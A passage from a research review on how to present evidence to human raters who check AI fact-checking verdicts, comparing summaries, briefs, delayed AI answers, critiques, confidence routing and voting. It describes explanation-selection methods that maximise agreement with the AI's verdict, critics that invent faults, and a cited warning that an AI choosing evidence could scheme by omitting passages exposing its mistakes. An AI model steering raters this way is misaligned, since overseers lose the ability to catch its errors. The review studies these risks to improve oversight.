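Workers took 142 seconds per verdict with full pages and 123 seconds with summaries, so they would give about 15% more verdicts in the same time with summaries. The paper's conclusion describes the gain as "nearly double", which contradicts its own measurements.

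Roitero and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy, but that doesn't prove the two displays are equally good. With 600 verdicts per group, the 95% margin of error is about five points, even if we treat every verdict as independent. For the pooled verdicts, which a developer would normally use, accuracy was four points higher with full pages, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The workers' accuracy was also too close to the 17% expected from guessing among six labels to fall much further.

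About 85% of the workers in each group went no further than the first search result. The experiment therefore mostly compared one page with one summary, which may be why the time saved was modest. It was a weak test of evidence overload, because workers with full pages were already limiting their own reading. It does suggest that the ranking matters a great deal, since most workers in either group will judge the statement from the first result even if it covers the wrong year or bill.

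Workers with summaries agreed with one another significantly more, although they were no more accurate. They may have agreed more because they all read the same few points, whereas people who skim a long page may notice different things. If reading the same points also makes their mistakes more alike, pooling five verdicts corrects fewer of them. The lower pooled score for summaries fits this explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

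Workers can't tell from a summary alone that it leaves out a decisive qualification, so all five may miss it. In this experiment the link opened only the summary, so they couldn't compare it with the original page. Roitero and colleagues told the model to give answers that were accurate but also "positive in nature", an odd requirement for evidence about false political claims. They acknowledge that summaries may omit important details, but they did not compare workers' accuracy on good and bad summaries. A link to the original page would let workers check the summary, though the click records suggest that few would use it.

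### Briefs made of questions and answers

An earlier experiment produced a clearer gain by giving people a short text to read before they started searching. Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, had crowdworkers check 500 claims with a search bar, either alone or with one of several kinds of brief:

- A passage brief was a single Wikipedia passage of up to 500 tokens.
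- An entity brief gave the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article on each person or thing named in the claim.
- A question-and-answer brief split the claim into about three questions, with an answer to each from a separate web search.

One claim was that the University of Wisconsin-Madison had basically invented Social Security. The question-and-answer brief explained what Social Security is, when Franklin Roosevelt introduced it and who proposed it.

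Question-and-answer briefs raised crowdworkers' accuracy by 10% compared with the search bar alone, but passage briefs did not raise it. All kinds of briefs reduced the time per claim, from 8.8 minutes to around seven. With graduate students who volunteered to check 100 claims, question-and-answer briefs raised accuracy by 4% and saved about 20% of the time. The volunteers spent twice as long on each claim as the crowdworkers and were more accurate to begin with, so they had less to gain.

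The question-and-answer briefs averaged about 170 words, less than half the maximum length of a passage brief. Being shorter may have helped, but they also drew on several searches, each aimed at one part of the claim. A single passage often covers only one part. As in most of the experiments so far, the amount and the kind of material changed together.

Briefs written by people worked better than those written by the model. The human authors had read a professional fact-check of the claim before choosing their questions, so they knew which points mattered. About 45% of the crowdworkers who received one of these briefs never used the search bar, and accuracy was lower without a search. The workers who skipped it may have been less careful, so the difference doesn't measure how much skipping the search lowered accuracy.

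A brief can mislead even when its answers are true. One example from Fan and colleagues concerns the claim that higher courts overturn close to 80% of the rulings of the Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court. One answer gives a typical reversal rate of around 70% for all such courts, and another gives the Ninth Circuit's rate as 2.5 cases per thousand. The first figure seems to cover only the cases that a higher court agreed to review, while the second seems to cover all of the Ninth Circuit's decisions. A rater who misses this difference may conclude that the claim is off by a factor of hundreds. A search might clear up the confusion, but the brief looks complete enough to make a search seem unnecessary.

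### Showing the AI's answer later

A developer can also delay the AI's material instead of shortening it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognized and suggested replacements, estimating how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

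Some people saw all this at once. Others had to click a button to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The researchers call these delays cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine for measures, such as checklists, that interrupt quick judgements and make people think.

Taken together, the three forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion immediately. People still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more than those who don't. A developer who adds one of these designs may therefore help raters who were already inclined to check the AI's suggestions, but annoy the others.

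The designs also differ in how much time they add. A 30-second wait is longer than the 19 seconds that summaries saved per verdict in Roitero and colleagues' experiment. Asking for a first verdict adds less time if raters would form one anyway, and it shows the developer what raters thought before they saw the AI verdict. However, a first verdict protects raters from a wrong AI verdict only if their own was right, and raters who stick to a wrong first verdict don't benefit from a correct AI verdict.

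Showing details only on request avoids clutter, but it can also hide errors. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied two versions of a program that estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed only a gauge with the overall result, while the other also coloured each word according to its effect on the score. After trying both, 74 users split evenly over which they preferred. Thirteen found the colours distracting, although workload ratings were the same for both versions.

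The colours also exposed mistakes. One user could not overlook that the colours marked "isolated", the word for their most negative thought, as unimportant. The gauge showed less detail, and nearly a quarter of the people who preferred it believed that it analysed the text as a whole, when both versions only added up scores for individual words.

Springer and Whittaker recommend starting with a simple display and offering details to those who want them. They measured preferences and trust but did not test whether people caught the program's errors. Hiding small errors may suit someone who only wants to use a program, but a rater's job is to find them. Few people opened links in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so many raters would probably never ask for the details.

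### Guided checking and what people learn from it

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, compared staged guidance with a summary and tested people again ten days later, without the AI. Althea is a fact-checking system that can look up a source's reputation, find earlier fact-checks, collect evidence and set out arguments for each side. In the exploratory version, people chose among these steps and gave provisional judgements as the evidence arrived. In the summary version, they got a suggested verdict with supporting sources.

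A control group read unrelated news. The researchers randomly assigned 640 people to these three groups and later recruited 321 more, who searched for evidence on their own.

| Group | Accuracy straight after the task | Accuracy on new claims ten days later | Returned after ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% | 67.3% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% | 45.8% |
| Althea, summary | 84.0% | 60.8% | 70.6% |
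| Althea, exploratory | 83.5% | 58.7% | 74.5% |

Both versions of Althea raised accuracy by about 25 points compared with unrelated news. People in the exploratory group used its checking steps about twice as often per claim as people in the summary group (5.5 times compared with 2.6), but they were no more accurate and didn't report a significantly higher workload. The extra material seems to have neither helped nor harmed the accuracy of immediate verdicts, although, going by the reported effect sizes, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about five points.

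The comparison can't show whether withholding the AI verdict makes a difference, because Churina and colleagues say in one place that the exploratory version gives no verdict and in another that it gives one after the guided review. Nearly all the claims also had published fact-checks for Althea to find, and the summary included the professional verdict, so both versions might help much less with a new sentence from a chatbot.

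Ten days later, neither Althea group did better on new claims than people who had read unrelated news. The group that had searched alone scored about 16 points higher than the rest. This result fits the final wave of Jain and colleagues' study, in which unassisted raters improved with practice but raters who saw the AI's conclusions did not.

But the researchers recruited the group that searched alone separately, and more than half of it did not return. If the weaker participants dropped out, the average of those who returned is too high. But for the whole group to have scored only 60%, the dropouts would have had to average about 46%, far below the group's 73.2% in the first session, so dropout alone is unlikely to explain the entire advantage. People who searched alone also worked under the same conditions both times, while the Althea groups practised with a tool and took the test without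 it.

Churina and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aslett and colleagues, which found that searching online unaided to evaluate misinformation can make people more likely to believe it.

How well raters work without the assistant may not matter to a developer whose raters always have it, but it matters more if they are supposed to catch the assistant's mistakes. On a benchmark of real claims, Althea did worst when the evidence was mixed or insufficient, scoring 0.23 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for claims that the evidence refuted. If raters learn little from working with Althea, they may be poorly prepared for the claims on which it most needs correcting.

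### Explanations chosen to convince

Different explanations may suit different raters and items. In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) trained a model to choose which explanation to show for each decision. They report that the selected explanations improved the performance of both experts and crowdworkers at Quizbowl, a trivia game.

The effect of such a system depends on what it selects for. *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (2024) describes a method called X-Selector. It predicts the user's decision $d_u$ for each possible set of explanations $x$, given the context $c$, and picks the set that should bring the decision closest to the AI's suggestion $d_{AI}$. With two possible verdicts, this means choosing the $x$ with the highest

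$$P(d_u = d_{AI} \mid c, x).$$

The formula rewards agreement with the AI, whether or not the AI is right. In a hypothetical example, the AI is right on 80% of items and a developer can choose between two kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Agree when AI is right | Agree when AI is wrong | Overall agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent argument | 90% | 80% | 88% | 76% |
| Pointer to a line in the source | 85% | 40% | 76% | 80% |

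A system that maximizes agreement would choose the fluent argument, even though the pointer leads to more correct verdicts. If the AI is right on only 60% of items, accuracy is 62% with the fluent argument and 75% with the pointer. Selecting for agreement therefore does more harm under confidence-based routing.

A related method in *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (2023) ranks explanations by how likely they are to move the user towards a target action. The user sees the most convincing one first and can ask for more. If the target is the AI verdict and that verdict is wrong, a rater who stops after the first explanation sees only the most convincing argument for the mistake and misses any later explanation that might have exposed it.

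Developers who have reference labels for past items could instead train the system on whether raters' final judgments were correct. That would remove the built-in preference for agreement, but the system could still choose badly on new kinds of items. Raters would find it hard to notice these bad choices because they don't see the explanations the system rejected.

### Highlighted answers

Highlighting keeps the full text on the screen and shows the rater where to look. *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) introduces explanations that connect a question to its answer through a source passage, for example by marking which phrase in the passage refers to the same person or thing as a phrase in the question. In a large user study, these explanations significantly improved untrained raters' ability to spot errors made by a question-answering AI.

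Marking the connection probably helps because it gives the rater something specific to check. If a question is about a 1951 film and the AI has taken its answer from a sentence about a remake, the rater can see the mismatch in the marked phrases. Similarly, when an answer was wrong in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, the highlighted path visibly ran through a wall.

Highlights can also make a wrong answer look well supported. In *HoT: Highlighted Chain of Thought for Referencing Supporting Facts from Inputs* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues had AI models mark the facts they took from a question and the places where they used them in the answer. The highlights helped people with limited time recognize correct answers more quickly and accurately, but also made them more inclined to believe wrong ones. These highlights draw attention to the numbers copied from a question, and an AI can copy all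 of them correctly and still miscalculate.

The two results are compatible if the highlights in the first study marked the step where errors occurred and those in the second marked steps that were usually sound. A developer could check how often the highlighted text includes the mistake. If it seldom does, the highlighting saves time mainly by leading raters to skip the part they need to read.

### Critiques that find more faults and invent more

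An AI can also help a rater by listing what may be wrong with an answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticize code written by ChatGPT. Contractors had inserted bugs into some of the code, so the researchers could count how many of those bugs each critique found. The AI critic caught more bugs than people paid to review the code did, but it also reported trivial problems and bugs that did not exist.

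To adjust the balance between real and false bug reports, the researchers had the critic write many critiques of the same code, scored them with a reward model and added a bonus for each passage of code that a critique singled out. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which found more of the real bugs but also reported more false ones. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones, so they seem to have filtered out some of the critic's mistakes.

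Newer models show the same trade-off. When Kumar and colleagues added a human-written summary to the source, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more faulty sentences but wrongly flagged far more correct ones. Suppose the rates they measured hold and a rater must check the model's flags on 1,000 sentences, 200 of them faulty.

| What the model saw | Real faults flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 168 | 248 |
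| Source and human summary | 186 | 560 |

The second list contains 18 more real faults and 312 more false alarms, or about 17 more false alarms for every extra fault. A rater who checked a random half of either list would find about 84 real faults among 208 flags in the first, or about 93 among 373 flags in the second.

False alarms can also change a rater's mind. The break-even formula applies here too, with $G$ as the gain in accuracy from a real point and $L$ as the loss from an invented one. The next point in a critique is worth showing only if $q$, the chance that it is real, exceeds $L/(G+L)$, or a somewhat higher threshold if reading time counts. If a real point raises accuracy by 30 percentage points and an invented one lowers it by 10, the threshold is 25% before counting reading time. If the critic lists its surest points first, the developer should end the critique where $q$ falls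 below the threshold.

The right length for a critique therefore depends on how well raters can recognize an invented fault. A rater can sometimes run computer code, which keeps $L$ small and makes a long critique worthwhile. A false objection to a historical claim may take a long search to disprove. If raters tend to accept such objections without searching, a short critique is safer, even though it will miss some real errors.

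## How to divide a fixed budget of rater attention

Some items may not need a rater. For those that do, a developer can spend rater time on more items, more raters per item or more material for each rater to read. Si and colleagues' workers needed an hour to reach 24 verdicts when they read passages. In the same time, raters who saw only ChatGPT's explanation could judge 59 claims once or about 20 claims three times. The best choice depends on how similar the raters' mistakes are and which mistakes do the most damage.

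### Which statements need a rater

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, give a rule for when to accept an AI verdict and when to ask a person. Their AI states a probability $x$ that a statement is true. They assume the probabilities are calibrated, so that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% really are true. A developer who accepts the likelier verdict is then right with probability $\max\{x, 1-x\}$. Let $V(x)$ be the share of statements that people judge correctly after seeing $x$. The developer should ask a person only if

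$$V(x) \geq \max\{x, 1-x\}.$$

Perfect reasoners would always meet this condition, because they could at least copy the AI. Real people may not, because laziness, distrust of AI and poor reasoning all lower $V$. The developer can measure $V$ without knowing the cause, by showing raters the probability and scoring their verdicts. The rule assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the display words it.

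Agarwal and colleagues measured $V$ in July 2024 with 1,501 online participants, who each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, produced without web access, and a link to a Google search. GPT-4o alone was right on 73.3% of the statements and participants on 73.5%, but which was more accurate depended on GPT-4o's confidence. Participants beat GPT-4o only on statements it gave a probability between 33% and 69%. At 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When GPT-4o was confident, they would have done better by accepting its answer.

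Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o rated it certain to be true than when it gave a probability of 50%. This would have been sensible if they had then accepted the AI's verdict, but they still overrode it too often. They seem to have done so mainly because they were overconfident in their own findings, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. Spending less time seems to have done little harm in itself.

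In a second stage, 2,000 new participants judged statements under several policies. The table converts their average times into rater minutes per 100 statements, counting statements the AI handled alone as zero.

| Who judges | Accuracy | Rater minutes per 100 statements |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 81 |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 74 |
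| AI if confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 27 |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 33 |

Having people judge everything with the AI's help took 74 minutes and was slightly less accurate than using the AI alone. Confidence-based routing took less than half as long and was more accurate than either. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements made no significant difference. The method in the last row took 33 minutes and produced 1.6 more correct verdicts than the AI alone, or one more for every 21 minutes.

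These participants followed the AI too little, whereas Jain and colleagues found that raters followed theirs too much. The two results are compatible because Jain and colleagues measured overreliance on sentences where the AI was unsure, while people in the newer experiment lost accuracy by overriding a confident AI. The people in the newer experiment also saw only a number, with no argument for it, and learned the right answer after each statement.

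As AI becomes more accurate, human review adds less. In an August 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol with web search was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements. They estimate that sending people the 13.9% it was least sure about would raise accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points, assuming people would respond to its probabilities as the 2024 participants did. If people spent as long on each statement as before, each extra correct verdict would require about 25 minutes of their time. Even that gain is uncertain, because 12 of the 20 apparent model mistakes the researchers audited were due to wrong or ambiguous reference labels.

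### More items or more raters per item

The developer has to decide how many raters to assign to each item that goes to people. Research on labelling tasks gives conflicting advice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) uses three collections of emotion labels to examine how well a few people's labels predict a whole panel's. A second additional label on the same item improved the prediction by less than half as much as the first. In simulations, spreading a fixed budget over many items beat concentrating it on a few in all 15 cases tested, significantly in 14.

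*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) favours more raters per item to get a statistically reliable test result. Accounting for some raters' consistent habits, such as being strict, raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in a collection of chatbot safety ratings, and from 9 to 20 in one on toxic comments.

The conflict probably arises because the goals differ. A developer can learn a good deal from one label about how a panel will see an item, but a few raters with unusual habits can distort a whole test. In both cases, people can reasonably disagree about the answer. But a factual claim usually has one right verdict, so the main reason to add a second or third rater is to cancel out individual mistakes.

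### Three quick verdicts or one slow one

Si and colleagues' figures make it possible to compare a vote among hurried raters with one careful verdict. Three explanation-only verdicts take 3.0 minutes, and one verdict with the passages takes 2.5. If each rater is right with probability $p$ and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

With explanations, $p$ was 0.87 where the explanation was right and 0.35 where it was wrong. Majority voting turns these into about 0.954 and 0.282. Since the explanation was right on 78% of claims, overall accuracy is

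$$0.78 \times 0.954 + 0.22 \times 0.282 \approx 0.81,$$

compared with 0.73 for one verdict with passages. The extra half minute does not explain the difference. If the developer asked for three verdicts on three quarters of the claims and one on the rest, the time would be the same as with passages, and accuracy would still be about 79%.

Voting is more accurate on average than a single passage-based verdict, but less accurate on claims where the explanation is wrong. If raters accept a mistake more often than not, a majority of them accepts it even more often. Over 100 claims, one passage-based verdict per claim would produce about 16 errors where the explanation is right and ten where it is wrong, while voting would produce about four and 16. Voting therefore avoids 13 errors where the explanation is right and adds nearly six where it is wrong, so the passages are the better choice if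 an error does more than about 2.2 times as much damage when the explanation is wrong as when it is right.

If the model under test and the assistant share a misconception, it may well do damage in training. Raters who accept the assistant's argument will approve the same mistake each time it appears, and training will reinforce it. Mistakes raters make on their own are more likely to vary from one claim to the next.

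Hiding the AI verdict from raters doesn't remove the problem if the developer then counts it as a vote. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a method in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their verdict stands. If not, another person decides. The table applies this method to Si and colleagues' figures, using raters who see only the passages. It also includes a vote among three such raters.

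| Method | Minutes per claim | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater with passages | 2.5 | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| Three raters with explanations | 3.0 | 95% | 28% | 81% |
| AI and one rater with passages, plus a second rater if they disagree | 3.2 | 96% | 29% | 81% |
| Three raters with passages | 7.6 | 89% | 56% | 81% |

All three voting methods reach the same average, but only the last one catches more than half of the AI's mistakes. It takes more than twice as long as the other two.

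### How independent raters' mistakes are

The calculations assume that raters make mistakes independently and that all claims within a group are equally hard. Neither assumption is likely to hold. If three raters with explanations always made the same mistakes, using all three would take three minutes and be no more accurate than using one.

Majority voting improves accuracy less in practice than the formula predicts. In Jain and colleagues' first wave, unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority, with about 5.5 raters per sentence. A majority of five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 90% of the time. Some sentences probably fool most people, so adding raters would not correct the majority's answer on them.

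A shared AI adviser could make this worse. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, describes the concern that many people will privately consult one authoritative source and lose the independence that makes a crowd accurate. But He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, found the opposite when they combined medical novices' individual diagnoses of lung cancer from scans into committees of three.

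| AI help | One novice | Committee of three | Committee if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| During training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| During diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |

In He and colleagues' study, novices who used the AI while diagnosing made mistakes that were less alike than those of novices without it, so their committees gained more from voting. They saw detailed measurements as well as the AI's probability of cancer, and they went against the AI in two thirds of the cases it got wrong. By contrast, Si and colleagues' workers accepted wrong explanations about two thirds of the time. A shared adviser is most likely to make voting less accurate when people follow its mistakes, so committees of raters who see explanations may do worse than the novices' committees.

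Voting can also work well. In *Scrutinizer* (2020), a small study of 40 claims about data, the majority of any three checkers was right every time, whether or not they used the software being tested. The individual mistakes may have been slips, such as consulting the wrong table, that other checkers would be unlikely to repeat.

Approval can require more or fewer votes than a simple majority. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) analysed 174,384 votes by 28 language models. In their mathematical model, shared mistakes leave an error rate that adding voters cannot remove. But the total loss was about 16% lower than under majority voting when the number of votes needed for approval depended on how serious each kind of error was. A developer who mainly fears approving false claims could therefore require all three raters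 to approve a claim.

### The cost of guarding against misleading evidence

A developer can also add material that helps raters notice misleading evidence, such as evidence for the other side, more of the text around a quotation, or a rating of the source. But raters then have to spend time reading this material on every item, including the many where the evidence isn't misleading.

Arguments for the other side have the best-documented effect. Si and colleagues' contrastive explanations raised accuracy where the ordinary explanation was wrong and lowered it where the ordinary explanation was right. Si and colleagues present reading times for the contrastive explanations only in a chart. In Parrish and colleagues' reading experiment, arguments for both answers added three seconds to the median time but did not improve accuracy. Reading opposing arguments may therefore take little extra time,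 and the larger drawback may be that raters abandon correct verdicts.

Actual evidence against a claim is also harder to find than evidence for it. *Automated Fact Checking in the News Room* (2019) tested a system that retrieved 488 sentences for 67 claims, about seven per claim. The system classed 30% of the sentences as supporting the claim, 14% as refuting it and the rest as merely related. If a developer required equal numbers of supporting and refuting sentences, the system would have to drop some of the support or add weak objections, and a well-established claim could look doubtful.

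Showing raters the sentence on either side of a quotation would help when the quotation omits a qualification in the next sentence. In the closest measurement, by Irons and colleagues, participants took 13 seconds longer with a full article than with three paragraphs and were not clearly more accurate. This is a poor guide to the benefit because a full article adds far more than two sentences. At about 240 words a minute, an extra 60 words would take 15 seconds to read, or 45 seconds for three quotations. This estimate doesn't show how often the extra words would change a verdict.

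In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), four language-technology researchers judged 20 claims with conflicting evidence and often answered "unsure". Accurate background on the media outlets made them more accurate, but a mixture that included AI-written backgrounds tended to mislead them. With so few people and claims, this shows only that source ratings can help raters or mislead them. A one-line rating should take a few seconds to read, but raters might also stop to question it, so a developer would need to time them.

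Even a small addition takes a lot of rater time when every item has it. Fifteen extra seconds on each of 100 claims adds up to 25 minutes, enough for ten more verdicts with passages.

### Checking only the suspicious claims

Raters may save time by looking for misleading evidence only where it seems likely. Suppose 5 of 100 claims rest on misleading evidence, and a one-minute check catches the problem half the time. The developer also has a system that flags 20 claims, including 4 of those 5.

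| What raters check | Minutes | Errors averted | Minutes per error averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 claims | 100 | 2.5 | 40 |
| The 20 flagged claims | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| The other 80 claims | 80 | 0.5 | 160 |

Checking the flagged claims gives most of the benefit in a fifth of the time. The developer could spend the 80 minutes saved on about 32 more verdicts with passages.

All of this depends on which claims the system flags. If it flags only claims where the AI is unsure, it will miss those where misleading evidence has made the AI confident. The 20 flagged claims might then include just one of the five. Checking them would prevent half an error in 20 minutes, no better than checking 20 claims at random. If they included none of the five, checking them would prevent no errors.

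Confidence scores based on agreement among repeated runs, like the one Jain and colleagues used, can be high even when the verdict is wrong. If the same misleading page comes first in every search, nearly all the runs may reach the same wrong verdict. Low-confidence sentences were still the best place to look for their assistant's mistakes, but more than half of the mistakes were in sentences that scored above the cut-off. Checking only low-confidence sentences can therefore save raters a lot of time but miss most of the errors.

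Raters can't reliably choose which claims need extra checking either. Fan and colleagues asked crowdworkers and volunteers how difficult each claim was to check, and their answers had little relation to their accuracy. They were as accurate on claims they called hard as on claims they called medium.

Disagreement among raters is a better clue, though a weak one. If three raters saw only Si and colleagues' explanations and made independent mistakes, at least one would reject the explanation on 73% of the claims where it was wrong and 34% of those where it was right. In a batch of 100 claims, they would flag about 43, including 16 of the 22 with wrong explanations, while 43 claims chosen at random would include about nine. If the raters tended to make the same mistakes, they would flag fewer of the claims with wrong explanations.

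Measured savings from targeting are smaller than in the invented example. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method that uses each new human label to estimate where the next one would be most useful. It matched the precision of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in one case and 4.5% fewer in another. The method is for estimating quantities precisely rather than catching individual errors, so these figures are only a rough guide.

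Since flags are imperfect, the developer should keep some rater time in reserve. In *ACT as Human* (2025), an AI critic chose which AI-made labels people should review. If the critic were perfect, people would need to review only as many labels as there were errors. But the critic missed some errors, and models trained on the resulting data performed slightly worse. Adding a 10% buffer to the human budget nearly closed the gap on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two.

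Part of the reserve should go to randomly chosen claims that the system did not flag, because nothing else will show whether the flags are working. In a batch of 5,000 claims with the same proportions as before, a developer could check 400 of the 4,000 unflagged ones. These checks should find two or three misleading cases if the flags catch four fifths of such cases, and about 12 if the flags miss them all.

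### Whether raters should see everything

There are arguments for giving raters all the material, even if this lowers their accuracy. People can audit a verdict later only if they know what evidence was available, and an item that looks unimportant may settle a claim. Raters may also have good reason to distrust whoever chose the evidence. Jain and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems might learn to scheme and sabotage the rating process. If such a system chose the evidence, it could leave out the passage that exposes its mistake.

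An audit needs a complete record, but raters don't have to read it while they judge. The developer can store every search result and open the record when someone disputes a verdict.

The argument from rare decisive facts is stronger. In the earlier reading model, raters were right 90% of the time if they read the decisive passage and 55% if they didn't. Suppose a short list omits that passage on 5% of claims, and reading the rest of the material takes one extra minute. Reading everything would then avert

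$$100 \times 0.05 \times 0.35 = 1.75$$

errors per 100 claims, at a cost of 57 minutes each. This is a poor use of time compared with ten minutes per error for good targeting, but it may be worth paying if an error could lead to a wrong drug dose.

Showing raters all the search results only partly addresses distrust of the AI. If the AI also wrote the search queries, the results cover only what it searched for and may leave out a damaging page. A search by the rater or by an unrelated system would be a better safeguard.

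People can also miss mistakes in the record they are shown, even when it is better organized. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) studied how people check AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Participants who saw a long record of the steps missed small but important errors. Displays that directed their attention to the steps gave them useful context but could also make unwarranted trust seem justified.

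Agarwal and colleagues found no range of AI probabilities for which withholding the number would make people more accurate, which favours disclosure in a narrower sense. However, they disclosed only a single number, which takes almost no time to read, and it barely helped on the statements that needed a person to judge them.

A compromise is to make all the material available without showing it first. Jain and colleagues' displays did this in part, with menus that raters could expand. The risk is that raters won't look, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened the links they were given. People used optional help more in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), where 22 participants checked claims in articles based on data. They opened each of four checking tools on 29% to 67% of the 156 claims they investigated. But they gave only about six verdicts each in sessions of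 about 24 minutes, so the study doesn't show whether people would keep opening the tools through a long shift. *FYI* also warns that checking every claim may increase people's workload.

If raters rarely open the extra material, the developer can require a full reading for a small random sample of items. Suppose an ordinary verdict takes 2.5 minutes and a full reading takes ten. If a second rater read everything for one item in 20, the total time would rise by 20%. Where the two verdicts differ, someone can check whether the short display left out the evidence that would have settled the claim.
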